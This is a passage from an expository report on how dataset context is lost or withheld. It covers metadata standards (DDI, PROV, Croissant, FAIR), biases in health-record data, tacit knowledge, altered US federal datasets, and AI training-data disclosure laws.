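The clinic can't define 0 as "missing", because that would turn every genuine zero into a gap. It needs a separate code for week 3, such as −9. A column definition can't explain the 85, because it applies to the whole column rather than one cell, but an extra column can show how many weeks each count covers.

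| week | cases | weeks_covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 42 | 1 |
| 3 | −9 | 0 |
| 4 | 85 | 2 |
| 5 | 41 | 1 |

The record for these columns, in the style of DDI, would contain the following.

| Variable | Definition | Valid values | Missing-value codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| week | Reporting week, ending on Friday | 1 or more | None |
| cases | New cases of the illness in the clinic's paper register | 0 or more | −9: clinic closed; −8: no report received |
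| weeks_covered | Number of weeks that the count covers | 0 or more | None |

Software that reads this record can leave week 3 out of a calculation and still treat a real 0 as a 0. But if it averages the other four counts, it gets 52 cases a week, when the clinic averaged 41.6. To get the correct figure, the analyst has to divide the 208 cases by the five weeks in the last column.

The second step is to record the table's origin. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes provenance in terms of entities, such as files and documents; activities, which use some entities and produce others; and agents, the people or programs responsible.

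| Entity | Activity that produced it | Made from | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly reports | Friday count | Paper register | Nurse |
| Original table | Export, with a 0 for any missing report | Weekly reports | Reporting software |
| Corrected table | Correction of week 3, after a call to the clinic | Original table | District clerk |

PROV has standard names for the links between these rows, such as `wasDerivedFrom`, so a program can follow them from the corrected table back to the paper register. If the district office later finds a fault in the reporting software, it can search for every table the software produced. Oceanographers traced data from the faulty Argo floats in a similar way, because the data included which float produced each profile.

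The third step is to describe the files for machine learning tools. Croissant, the format that NeurIPS requires, has fields for the dataset as a whole (such as its name, creator and licence), for each file and for each column. Following MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), the entry for the column of cases could look like this:

```json
{
  "@type": "cr:Field",
  "@id": "weekly/cases",
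  "description": "New cases. -9: clinic closed; -8: no report received.",
  "dataType": "sc:Integer",
  "source": {
    "fileObject": { "@id": "clinic.csv" },
    "extract": { "column": "cases" }
  }
}
```

The `source` entry lets a program find the column, and the `dataType` line identifies its values as whole numbers. But the specification lists no property for missing-value codes, so the meaning of −9 has to go in the prose description. A program that doesn't interpret the description would average 40, 42, −9, 85 and 41 and get 39.8, which looks normal. It would be safer to leave the week 3 cell empty and give the reason in another column, because Croissant lets producers attach a table of codes and their labels.

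Producers can add PROV terms to a Croissant file, along with a checksum for each data file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it shows whether the file has changed since the producer described it.

A Croissant description is still normally separate from the data. RDDAC's *Croissant Manifest* explains that one dataset's units and descriptions exist only in its Croissant metadata. This prevents copies of the documentation from contradicting each other, but someone who receives only the data files has no units. The clinic has the same problem, because a colleague who emails `clinic.csv` to a researcher may send none of the three parts of the record.

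### What the FAIR principles require

In 2016 a group of researchers, publishers and funders published the FAIR principles, which ask producers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable for computers as well as people. To follow them, the clinic would give the table a permanent identifier, list it in a searchable catalogue and let people retrieve its metadata by a standard method, even after the data are gone. The metadata should use shared vocabularies and include a clear licence and detailed provenance. The data need not be open to everyone, as long as the conditions for access are clear.

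The FAIR principles don't prescribe a format or define how much provenance is "detailed". They also don't require the data to be accurate. If someone gave the 1994 version of German Credit a permanent identifier, a licence and a machine-readable codebook, it could be as FAIR as the corrected version while still labelling single men as women.

### An audit of four medical imaging datasets

Muthu and Shalen checked how much of this information four widely used datasets provide in a form that software can read. The datasets were LIDC-IDRI (chest scans), BraTS (brain scans), CheXpert (chest X-rays) and the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (images for ten tasks). A dataset scored one point for each of 22 items that software could read, and half a point for each item that existed only in another form, such as an accompanying paper.

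| Category | LIDC-IDRI | BraTS | CheXpert | Decathlon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance (5 items) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| Quality documentation (2 items) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| All categories (22 items) | 6.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 29% |

Muthu and Shalen were proposing their own standard, VIDS, and the 22 items are the ones it covers. A dataset in their format scores 100% by design, while older datasets lose points for lacking, for example, a file that marks them as a dataset. Some items also fit badly, such as the annotator's credentials for CheXpert, whose labels come from software that read radiologists' reports.

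The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the individual findings are easier to trust because anyone can check them. For example, three of the four datasets have no record of who or what produced each annotation.

The audit only partly supports the format view. LIDC-IDRI's creators described their annotation procedure in a paper but left most of it out of the data files, much as the view predicts. For CheXpert and the Decathlon, Muthu and Shalen found no quality documentation, so there may have been no context to lose in copying. They attribute the gaps to the lack of a standard requiring this information, and this explanation is also the best argument for adopting the standard they propose.

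### What Croissant files contain

MLCommons (2026), the organisation behind the Croissant format, counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant files. Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate these files automatically, but NeurIPS warns authors that the sites fill in only the "core" fields, such as the dataset's name, web address and licence, and the names and types of its columns. For the clinic's original table, an automatic file would list two columns of whole numbers called "week" and "cases", which anyone could see by opening the table.

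Software is good at this part of the job. Al Attrach and colleagues wrote a program that generates Croissant files from the data alone. It produced valid files for 24 of the 25 datasets they tested from the 2025 conference, and its column types agreed with those in the authors' own files 97.9% of the time. But they write that software cannot safely infer even a dataset's description, creator or licence from the files. They add that Croissant's structural metadata does not cover how people collected the data or chose whom to include, and recommend datasheets for that. So the 700,000 files are good evidence that the format has spread, but very weak evidence that the datasets' context is recorded too.

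NeurIPS has tried to close this gap. In 2025 it already required a Croissant file with each new dataset, although authors whose file types Croissant could not handle needed to give only general information and a list of files, according to NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ*. In 2026 it added eight "Responsible AI" items:

- limitations, including uses that the authors advise against
- known or suspected biases
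- personal or sensitive information
- suitable uses, with evidence that the data measure what they should
- social impact
- whether any of the data are synthetic
- the datasets from which this one derives
- how people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled the data

The last two use PROV terms. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) expect the answers to reduce misuse and misleading conclusions. These items cover most of the context that automatically generated files lack, and NeurIPS may reject a submission that omits them. But its online validator checks only that the file follows the format, that the required fields are present and that the data load. Reviewers also check that the information is there and, unlike the validator, could notice a poor answer.

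It is too early to know how good the answers are, but research papers give some idea of what authors write without such a requirement. More than 99% of the papers that Arda and colleagues examined gave the dataset's name, description and creator, but fewer than 25% described missing data or how the authors had filled gaps.

Records for AI models have a similar imbalance. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated lists of what went into models on Hugging Face. Basic fields were common, but none of the lists had an entry for intended use or ethical considerations. This is partly due to the software that made the lists, which may have missed information that the models' creators had published elsewhere.

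### Empty fields, competing standards and awkward caveats

One objection to machine-readable metadata is that a valid record can contain almost nothing, as Muthu and Shalen's example shows. They converted 100 scans from LIDC-IDRI, whose creators had kept the radiologists anonymous. The new records list the annotator as "Radiologist Panel" and the date as 2004–2010. The dataset passed all 21 of the standard's checks, although users still cannot find out who outlined which tumour, or when. It also passed even though 27 of its 89 annotated patients were in the lowest category for agreement between radiologists.

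Muthu and Shalen set this low bar on purpose. They argue that a bad dataset in their format is at least "visibly bad", because a buyer can see that the annotator is anonymous or the agreement poor. This is a fair reply for empty or vague fields, but not for false ones. The 1994 codes for German Credit would pass any format check, and if someone entered them in a Croissant file, every program that read it would label the same 310 borrowers as women. Machine-readable metadata could spread such an error faster than a web page does. It could spread the correction just as fast, but only to people who take the record from the original source rather than an old copy.

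Another objection is that standards multiply. DDI alone has three main specifications. In 2026, Muthu and Shalen proposed VIDS for medical images, and Kirchhoff and colleagues proposed another format, MAP, for collections of them. Each new standard means more conversions, and conversion can lose metadata as well as data. For example, the clinic's −9 has its own field in DDI but ends up in a sentence in Croissant.

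Supporters reply that the newer standards build on older ones. Google Research's *Croissant* presents the format as an extension of schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites already use, and Croissant borrows its provenance terms from PROV. MAP's designers kept it small so people could add its fields to other formats. This avoids some duplication, but MLCommons leaves interpreting the borrowed terms to whoever reads a Croissant file, so a program can load the clinic's table correctly and still ignore its entire history.

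People can also interpret the same field differently. The people who checked the AI-written Croissant fields for Arda and colleagues had an agreement score of −0.09 on "publisher", slightly worse than chance. They differed on whether it meant the site that hosted the dataset, the conference or journal, or the authors' institution. A clearer definition would probably fix this.

Caveats are harder to fit into fields. Croissant has a yes-or-no field where the clinic can indicate that its dataset keeps changing, but the clinic has to explain in prose that late reports can alter the previous eight weeks and that the week after a closure can look like an outbreak. Croissant has room for these explanations, and they help people who read them, but ordinary software can only display them.

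Producers can record some caveats as data, as the clinic did with its column for the number of weeks covered. Software can use that column in calculations, and the column would survive conversion to CSV when the rest of the record did not. But the clinic could add the column only because somebody had realised that a count might cover two weeks.

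## The view that much context cannot be written down

The explanations based on cost and file formats both assume that somebody could write down a dataset's context. Some researchers who study how scientists work doubt this. They argue that data depend on local habits that the people involved can't fully describe, and that no producer can list every fact future users might need. If they are right, better rewards and formats would help, but users would still lack some context.

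Habits of this kind are tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and have not written down or cannot write down. *From Data Creator to Data Reuser* (Borgman and Groth, 2025) borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how something works. The nurse at the clinic with weekly counts of 40, 42, 0, 85 and 41 knows that she counts cases on Fridays, and can easily write this down. She also knows how to decide whether a tired, feverish patient is a case. She could write a rule for that, but another nurse might apply the same rule differently.

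Early weather forecasters could hardly have foreseen what climate scientists would need. Forecasters have collected daily readings since the 1850s, mainly to predict the next few days. Week-old readings hardly help with that, so until recent decades forecasters gave storing them a low priority, as Edwards, Mayernik and colleagues (2011) explain in *Science friction*. Climate scientists later wanted the same readings to measure change over decades, so they needed to know when each station had moved or changed its instruments. If a station moves 100 metres uphill, its readings may fall by about 0.6 °C. Forecasters can allow for the drop within days, but climate scientists who don't know about the move may mistake it for cooling.

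Edwards and colleagues compare the ideal of complete metadata to a problem they attribute to Spinoza, that knowing one fact about the world requires knowing every fact about it.

### Van der Lei's rule and the distance between producer and user

Johan van der Lei concluded in *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991) that people should use data only for the purpose for which it was collected. He called this the first law of medical informatics, the study of how medicine handles information. According to Peek and Rodrigues in *Three controversies in health data science* (2018), his reason was that people easily misinterpret health data outside its original context.

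Under this rule, the district health office could keep using the clinic's counts to order medicine, but could not search them for outbreaks. This would prevent a false alarm over the 85, but it would also keep anyone from spotting a real outbreak in the counts.

Under the rule, a change of purpose is the main danger. *On the Reuse of Scientific Data* (2017) still listed the effect of the original motive on later reuse as a question for research. Borgman and Groth count purpose as only one of six "distances" between producer and user. The others are differences in field and in methods, whether the two work together, how carefully the data were documented and stored, and how much time has passed. The greater the distance, the more work reuse takes and the less likely it is to succeed. By this reasoning, a close colleague with a new purpose may be able to reuse the data more safely than a stranger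 with the original one. But Borgman and Groth offer only comparisons, so a user can't tell from their theory what distance is too great for reuse.

*All Data Are Local* (Loukissas, 2019) recommends studying "data settings" instead of datasets, because people make data at a particular time and place, with the instruments they have, for a particular audience. One of Loukissas's sources was the Digital Public Library of America, which combines the catalogues of many institutions. Borgman and Groth note that his list of the date formats in its records has several hundred entries and fills eight pages. Software can convert most formats, but it can't determine whether "about 1900" means within two years at one library and within twenty at another.

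*Uses and Reuses of Scientific Data* (Pasquetto, Borgman and Wofford, 2019) examines how scientists in two large research consortia used other people's data. They often used the data for comparison, for example to calibrate an instrument, and less often reanalysed them or combined them with their own. When they did reanalyse or combine data, most preferred to work with the people who had produced them. Pasquetto and colleagues explain this by the skill each task requires. A scientist making a comparison has to know enough to judge whether the data are good, while building the data into a new experiment takes much of the producers' expertise.

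A preference for working with producers is weak evidence that documents could never be enough, since producers also bring skills, contacts and perhaps a well-known name. Borgman and Groth also report from the same research that scientists who wanted data for a new purpose rarely found the documentation sufficient, and contacted the producers. That fits the view that some context cannot be written down, but it would also happen if the producers had written too little.

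### Metadata that people had to explain

Edwards and colleagues watched scientists try to write context down, and they use the term "metadata friction" for the time, energy and attention this takes. In one international comparison of climate models, which involved hundreds of runs, some interviewees estimated that describing a single model run took up to two days.

This argument is as much about the effort of writing things down as about tacit knowledge. A smaller project is better evidence that written descriptions can fail even when people make the effort. Ten climate modelling groups brought their models to a workshop, where the organisers asked each group to fill in a questionnaire for an online catalogue. The modellers used different words for similar things and did not always understand the categories. One question was whether their model's diffusion was implicit or explicit. Some modellers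 guessed, some asked the organisers and others left the field blank.

Afterwards the organisers found many faults in the answers and began correcting them in a private spreadsheet. They never transferred the corrections to the catalogue because, as insiders, they already understood the situation and saw little gain in it. In 2009 the catalogue's developers demonstrated it online to more than 25 people with long experience of climate models or the software behind them. Within minutes, audience members were asking what the labels meant.

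The workshop was a hard test because the organisers decided to use the catalogue at short notice and few groups had spent much time on the questionnaire beforehand. The spreadsheet also shows that people could write down much of the missing context once they had talked about it. But the later confusion is harder to blame on haste, because the audience had about as much in common with the modellers as outsiders could and still needed somebody to explain the words.

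Edwards and colleagues think of metadata partly as a conversation. At a research centre that developed environmental sensors, they found almost no formal metadata in daily use, although people constantly exchanged data by email and on memory cards. One scientist and an engineer had spent most of four years learning each other's vocabulary.

People may also leave out a fact because they don't know it is unusual. In a long-running network of American ecological research sites, scientists knew the quirks of their own sensors but often did not know how other sites took measurements. Somebody who has only seen one way of measuring rainfall has no reason to describe it. A form with a question about the gauge would help, but only if its writer knew that gauges differ.

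### What doctors record

Doctors and hospitals keep medical records to treat patients and bill for the treatment. Researchers want the same records because they already exist and cover millions of people.

The problem list in a patient's record is meant to show current illnesses. Peek and Rodrigues cite a study by Ancker and colleagues in which some primary care doctors updated the list at 5% of visits and others at 60%. Suppose two doctors at these extremes work in different neighbourhoods, and each has 100 patients who have just developed diabetes. If each doctor is equally likely to update the list at every visit, and the first update adds the diabetes, then after four visits per patient about 19 of one doctor's patients and 97 of the other's would have diabetes on their lists. A researcher could easily conclude that diabetes was five times as common in one neighbourhood as in the other.

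A codebook that defined the list as "illnesses noted by the doctor" would be correct for both doctors but would not prevent the mistake. The doctors may not know that their habits are unusual. But Ancker and colleagues measured those habits, so this context could have been written down.

Billing also affects what gets recorded. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of patients given intravenous fluids for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Albumin costs more than crystalloids, the alternative, and patients who get it are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis. Among patients given crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code. The following invented figures describe two groups that are equally ill and equally likely to die.

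| Fluid | Severe cases (deaths) | Milder cases (deaths) | Patients with a sepsis code | Death rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 20 (10) | 80 (4) | All 100 | 14% |
| Crystalloids | 20 (10) | 80 (4) | The 20 severe cases | 50% |

A researcher who selected patients by the billing code would think that albumin prevented most of the deaths, even though it has no effect in this example.

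Relatively few misread records can distort a study's results. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (2011), Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues compared a simple search for pneumonia patients with a reliable set of cases. The search results closely matched that set, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate.

Even the existence of a measurement can be informative. Researchers often include only patients who have a certain measurement, such as at least one blood pressure reading, and Peek and Rodrigues point out that this tilts the sample towards older and sicker people. They also cite a review of 107 studies that used medical records to predict patients' risks, none of which had examined the effect of such missing measurements.

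### The timing of laboratory tests

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information the decision to order a test carries. They used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients who visited two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006, and chose 272 common laboratory tests. For each test, they randomly picked one occasion per patient and tried to predict whether the hospitals' records would show the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

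They compared the test result with the timing of the test, allowing for age, sex and race in each case. The result included whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The timing included the hour, the day of the week and, if the patient had taken the test before, how long ago.

For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), having had the test was associated with a patient's chance of survival, whatever the result. For most of these tests, patients who had been tested had a higher risk of death. For 22 tests they had a lower risk, including some that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol. Agniel and colleagues then looked at patients who had taken the same test twice. Timing or results improved the predictions of survival for 174 tests, and for 118 of those (68%) timing predicted survival better than results did.

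The white blood cell count, which can reveal an infection, gives the clearest example.

| Result | Timing of the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Too high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Too low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| Too high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

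Patients with a normal blood test result at 4 am were more likely to die than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm. The hour did not cause the deaths, but doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they seldom repeat a blood test within a day unless something worries them. The doctor may have noticed the patient's colour or breathing, or something in the history, and the record often contains no trace of that judgement other than the timing of the test. Patients tested at night are also more often staying in the hospital, which explained part of the difference but not all of it.

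The study partly supports the tacit-knowledge view. A doctor's unease is very hard to put into a field, and it mattered more than the laboratory result for most of the tests where either helped. But the study also counts against the view, because the unease was reflected in the timing of tests, which the records already included. Agniel and colleagues conclude that medical records are unsuitable for many questions if researchers ignore context, but that researchers who include the timing in their models can learn more about patients' health.

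To do that, they have to know what the timing means at a particular hospital. If a hospital started taking blood from every inpatient at 4 am, a test at that hour would no longer suggest that a clinician was worried, but the timestamps would look the same. Agniel and colleagues accept that a model built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals. They deliberately used simple models, each covering one kind of test, so their counts compare timing with results and do not measure how well anyone could predict survival. Some of the differences between hours may also be biological, since the body's chemistry changes over the day.

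### Asking the producer, working together and limiting access

The obvious advice is to talk to whoever made the data. One call to the clinic would explain the 0 in week 3, just as the analysts of hospital births learned what their zeros meant by asking. A conversation also helps with questions that neither side could have listed in advance, because each answer can prompt another question.

For more ambitious reuse, the advice is to collaborate with somebody who has tacit knowledge of the data and can see the analysis before it is published. This can take a lot of time. One researcher at the sensor centre said first-time users might need answers to two or three emails a day.

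Limiting access is a weaker form of van der Lei's rule. The Finnish Social Science Data Archive, for example, holds some datasets that users can download only with permission from the depositor or creator. That person can then ask how the data will be used and object to the plan.

Data producers have their own reasons for wanting researchers to consult them. Emil Chiauzzi and Paul Wicks worked for PatientsLikeMe, a website where more than 600,000 people have shared details of their illnesses. In *Digital Trespass* (2019), they warn that outside researchers who don't know the biases familiar to the site's staff can misread its data. For example, members list pets and disabled parking stickers as "treatments", so a program that counts treatments could include dogs. The warning is reasonable, but that fact would fit in one line of a codebook. The company also earned part of its income from research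 partnerships, so it had a commercial interest in researchers coming to it first.

### Absent producers and the value of reuse

The people who produce data eventually leave or die, and then nobody can ask them about it. At the sensor centre, the data were usually tracked by graduate students, who would later leave. Climate researchers now find the weather notes that volunteers have transcribed from nineteenth-century ships' logs useful, although they cannot ask the sailors how they read their thermometers. A strict version of van der Lei's rule would permanently bar researchers from using those logs.

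Conversation also works badly for popular datasets. *Use and users of a social science research data archive* (Late and Kekäläinen, 2020) reports that users downloaded data from the Finnish archive 10,346 times between 2015 and 2018, and that one dataset accounted for 630 of those downloads. An hour's conversation for each of those 630 downloads would have taken the producer nearly four months of full-time work. Many of the archive's downloads were for coursework and student theses, where users may need less help, but even a tenth of those hours would be a lot to ask of a volunteer. Once documentation is written, additional readers take up none of the producer's time.

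There is some evidence that documentation also helps users. Borgman and Groth cite a survey of 1,480 users of a large American social science archive, who were more satisfied when the documentation was good, though satisfied users can still misinterpret the data.

Lamb, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *The challenges of open data sharing for qualitative researchers*, question the assumption that producers understand their data best. Some researchers think only the original interviewers can interpret interviews and similar material. Lamb and colleagues argue that interviewers may well have important knowledge of the context, but that other people can have knowledge that is just as important. They cite an experiment in which six experts read the same group discussion and largely agreed on the basic themes but packaged them differently.

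This argument applies better to interviews than to the clinic's table. A conversation can have several worthwhile readings, but whether the clinic closed in week 3 is a matter of fact, and the nurse knows the answer. Producers can still be wrong about how to use their data, though. GDELT's own blog praised the mistaken article about kidnappings in Nigeria, so the project might have reassured a journalist who asked for its opinion.

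The most practical objection is how much people would lose. Peek and Rodrigues describe a study of 10.9 million Australians that linked government health insurance records with records of cancers and deaths. Cancer was 24% more common among people who had had a CT scan, which uses X-rays, after allowing for age, sex and year of birth. Until then, knowledge of the risk from medical radiation had come largely from a single study of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Another study, of more than 10 million births in England, estimated that the 2007 ban on smoking in enclosed public places prevented 991 stillbirths and 430 newborn deaths in four years.

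Neither result is certain. Some Australians may have had a scan because of an undetected cancer, although the researchers excluded cancers found within a year of the scan. Care of newborns in England was probably improving anyway. These problems are common in research without a randomised experiment, and asking the clerks who entered the records would not have solved them. Nobody could have run an experiment on a national smoking ban, so without reusing the records, researchers would have learned much less.

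Lamb and colleagues add an ethical reason to reuse data. Research participants give their time and sometimes relive painful experiences, so researchers should make good use of what they have already said, if they consented to its reuse, before asking others to do the same.

The rule would even have excluded some of the best evidence for it, since Agniel and colleagues studied medical records that had been made for treatment and billing. Curty, Crowston and colleagues (2017) also broke it in *Attitudes and norms affecting scientists’ data reuse*. Using 595 scientists' answers to an existing survey, they found that distrust of other people's data was not a major obstacle to reuse, and that scientists who found reuse efficient and effective did more of it. The survey's designers had not planned it around any theory, so Curty and colleagues had to group the questions to suit their own theory,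 and left out a few that did not fit. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the result shows that scientists are willing to reuse data, but not that they interpret them correctly.

### Softer versions of the rule

Few people now defend the rule as van der Lei stated it. Peek and Rodrigues set out both sides and think there may be no definite right answer. Borgman and Groth want producers to consider who is likely to use the data and to spend their effort accordingly. For a dataset on a region's energy use, climate modellers might need detailed metadata about when each measurement was made, while teachers might need an introduction to the subject. Lamb and colleagues accept reuse if the participants have consented, the producers describe how they collected the data, and the new researchers think about their own assumptions.

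These versions are much easier to accept, partly because they claim less. If reuse becomes harder by degrees, then documentation, shared methods and a working email address can all help, as can the remedies suggested by the other explanations. The original claim is surely still right that no document will cover every question. Edwards and colleagues take roughly this position, regarding formal metadata as a powerful resource that people usually need to supplement with conversation.

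Conversation can also improve the documents. When the first researcher calls about week 3, the clinic can add the answer to the file so that the second researcher won't have to call. Over the years, the file would come to answer the questions users had, rather than the ones a producer expected. But producers have to be willing to write their answers down. Pasquetto and colleagues observe that producers can trade what only they know for a place in a collaboration, and they would have less to trade if the file contained all their knowledge.

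## The view that context is often withheld on purpose

On this view, some producers know how their data were made and what is wrong with them, but keep this to themselves because they expect that publishing it would bring a lawsuit, help a competitor, expose somebody's private life or anger a superior. These are stronger reasons for withholding context than the hope of a place in a collaboration, and better forms and file formats would not persuade these producers to publish it.

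A blank field is poor evidence of intent, because the producer may have forgotten the answer rather than hidden it. But some producers openly say that they withhold information. In January 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok AI models, asked a court to stop California from enforcing a law on the disclosure of training data. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of the company's datasets as trade secrets. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when a project no longer requires it. These precautions show that a lack of time to write the information down is not the only reason it is missing.

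The view explains much less of the missing context in older research data. As far as anyone knows, nobody had anything to gain by hiding what code 2 meant in the German Credit dataset.

### Lawsuits and competitors

Developers train AI models on text and images from across the web, much of it copyrighted, and American law is unsettled on whether they may do so. A list of sources would help copyright owners decide whom to sue. Shen, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if obeying it would lead to much larger claims under copyright or privacy law.

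Even public training data can carry legal risks that its labels don't show. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit by AI researchers and legal experts, traced 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that can teach a model to follow instructions. The auditors looked for each dataset's original sources and licence, which sets out what others may do with the data. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and that error rates were above 50%.

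Most of this was probably carelessness. The auditors could correct many entries from the original papers and web pages, so the creators had not hidden their terms. But the group's later work suggests why a developer might not want to list its sources in full. In an audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the underlying material came with limits on commercial use. Another audit, of 14,000 web domains, found that many sites had added restrictions on automated collection between 2023 and 2024.

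A developer can defend this kind of secrecy to its shareholders, but hardly to a novelist who wants to know whether it used her books. Disclosing lawful training might cost the developer some legal fees, but secrecy about unlawful training keeps the novelist from making a claim she is entitled to make.

Competition is a more respectable reason for withholding context. xAI gives the example of a model trained on legal documents. Every developer knows about the courts' own websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source may get a better model, and rivals could copy the idea once it was disclosed. This argument is strongest for the mixture of sources and the cleaning methods, which take money and experiments to get right. It is much weaker for when collection ended or whether the data include personal information, because knowing these wouldn't help a rival much.

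*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people. xAI can reply that its secret is the selection, and it cites an earlier ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. That protects the selection from rivals, but it gives the people whose work was selected no reason to accept the secrecy.

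### The privacy of patients, annotators and households

Privacy is the easiest reason to defend, because withholding data for privacy protects the people in it as well as the producer. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* withheld its dataset because it contained patients' health information and the names of staff. The paper instead provided a sample with anonymous identifiers and small random changes to dates and measurements. Readers can't repeat the study exactly, but they know what is missing and why.

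The people who label data may also want to stay anonymous, as the radiologists behind the LIDC-IDRI chest scans did. Most analysts have little use for their names, since a code number for each radiologist would usually show whether one drew tumours larger than the others did. In a small hospital, though, colleagues might still guess who that was.

Producers can also withhold more than privacy requires. The US Census Bureau adds random errors, called noise, to its counts so that nobody can work out a household's answers. Some of the noisy counts are negative or fractional, and the bureau adjusts them to look like ordinary counts. Suppose a street has no children and the noise is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The noisy counts average 0, the correct figure. Replacing the negative counts with 0 would raise the average to 0.6, and 1,000 such streets would appear to have about 600 children.

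A researcher could avoid this bias by using the unadjusted noisy counts. Privacy was a good reason to add the noise, but not to withhold the counts. *Equitable differential privacy* explains that releasing them would not, in theory, have weakened anyone's privacy, but that the bureau chose to publish only adjusted data so that the figures would be consistent. Many users objected, and one sued under the Freedom of Information Act in October 2022. The bureau published files of unadjusted counts in 2023.

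### Pressure from above

People who record data may have to please whoever reads the totals. *The false reporter will get a praise*, an interview study of maternity and newborn care in Ethiopia, describes a health system that focused on numbers, gave staff reasons to falsify them and discouraged true reports. Most participants said that falsification had stopped where they worked, and often credited a programme that checked the data and taught staff to use them. Some were hesitant to discuss their own conduct, so these accounts may be too favourable. A nurse who has inflated a count can't add a note saying so, and would probably also answer falsely if the form asked about known errors.

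People under pressure can also change the description of data that was recorded honestly. On 5 March 2025, the "gender" column in a US Department of Veterans Affairs dataset was renamed "sex". The dataset covers veterans' use of health care in 2021 and, until then, had not changed since its publication in 2022. Its change log was still empty on 1 May.

Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, looked for similar edits in other federal health datasets. They used Microsoft Word's comparison tool to check descriptions and column names from early 2025 against older copies in the Internet Archive. Mather (2025), in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, a post on a forum for users of federal data, quotes the main figures.

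| Finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Examined | 232 |
| Substantially altered | 114 (49% of those examined) |
| "Gender" changed to "sex" | 106 (93% of those altered) |
| Classification changed, such as column headings | 89 (78%) |
| Only the description changed | 25 (22%) |
| Change logged or otherwise indicated | 15 (13%) |

In the other 99 altered datasets, users had no notice of the change. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* adds that 72% of the changes were made in March, and that "social determinants of health" had become "non medical factors" in four datasets.

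The new label can mislead because sex usually refers to biological characteristics and gender to social roles or identity. Suppose an analyst links a survey that asked people their gender with hospital records of their sex at birth. If both columns are now called "sex", a transgender woman appears as female in one and male in the other. The analyst may take the mismatch for a typing error and delete her record, along with those of most other transgender people in the data. A later study of the linked file would find almost no transgender people and no sign that any had been removed. An analyst who compares an old download with a new one could also conclude that the agency had changed its question, when it had changed only the heading.

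Many datasets had no archived copy, so the study's figure of 49% may not hold for federal data in general. Freilich and Kesselheim compared words, not numbers, so they have no evidence that anyone altered the values. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the description more consistent, because the old one had used both terms for the same data.

The effort of documentation is an unconvincing explanation for the missing log entry, since one takes a minute to write. File formats don't explain it either, because the Veterans Affairs dataset had a log. Pressure from above seems more likely. A presidential directive of 20 January 2025 told agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender", and Freilich and Kesselheim think the edits may have been meant to comply with it. They write that the agencies had issued no statement confirming or explaining the changes. Kesselheim told Euronews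 (2025) that the edits "might be politically motivated", and the evidence supports little more than that. The directive was public, and some staff may simply have been hurrying through a long list.

An elected government can choose the words its agencies use and the questions in its next survey. But changing a heading from "gender" to "sex" doesn't change the question people answered in 2021, and an empty change log is hard to defend to any user.

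The Journalist's Resource reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed 203 databases altogether between 21 January and 11 February 2025. Freilich, Price and Kesselheim (2025), in *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government*, point out that political suppression of data predates this administration, citing 1996 and 2003 laws that blocked funding and data sharing for research on gun violence. FedScoop's opinion article *Save public health data to save American lives* (November 2025) described further losses, including cuts to health agency staff. Volunteers, universities and newsrooms have copied many datasets to other sites. Independent copies can't explain changes, but they let users detect them, which is how Freilich and Kesselheim found the edits.

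### What the European Union and California require

Producers who have reasons to stay silent are unlikely to answer the questions in a voluntary datasheet, so the usual remedy for deliberate withholding is to require disclosure by law. The two main laws on AI training data are the European Union's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013).

Providers of general-purpose models have to use a European Commission template for the summaries that the AI Act requires. It has sections on the provider and the model, the data sources, and how the provider processed the data. Providers have to list the names of large public datasets, the web domains from which they collected the most data, and the identifiers of their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages). They also have to give information about synthetic (AI-generated) data and the removal of illegal content.

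AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary has to cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
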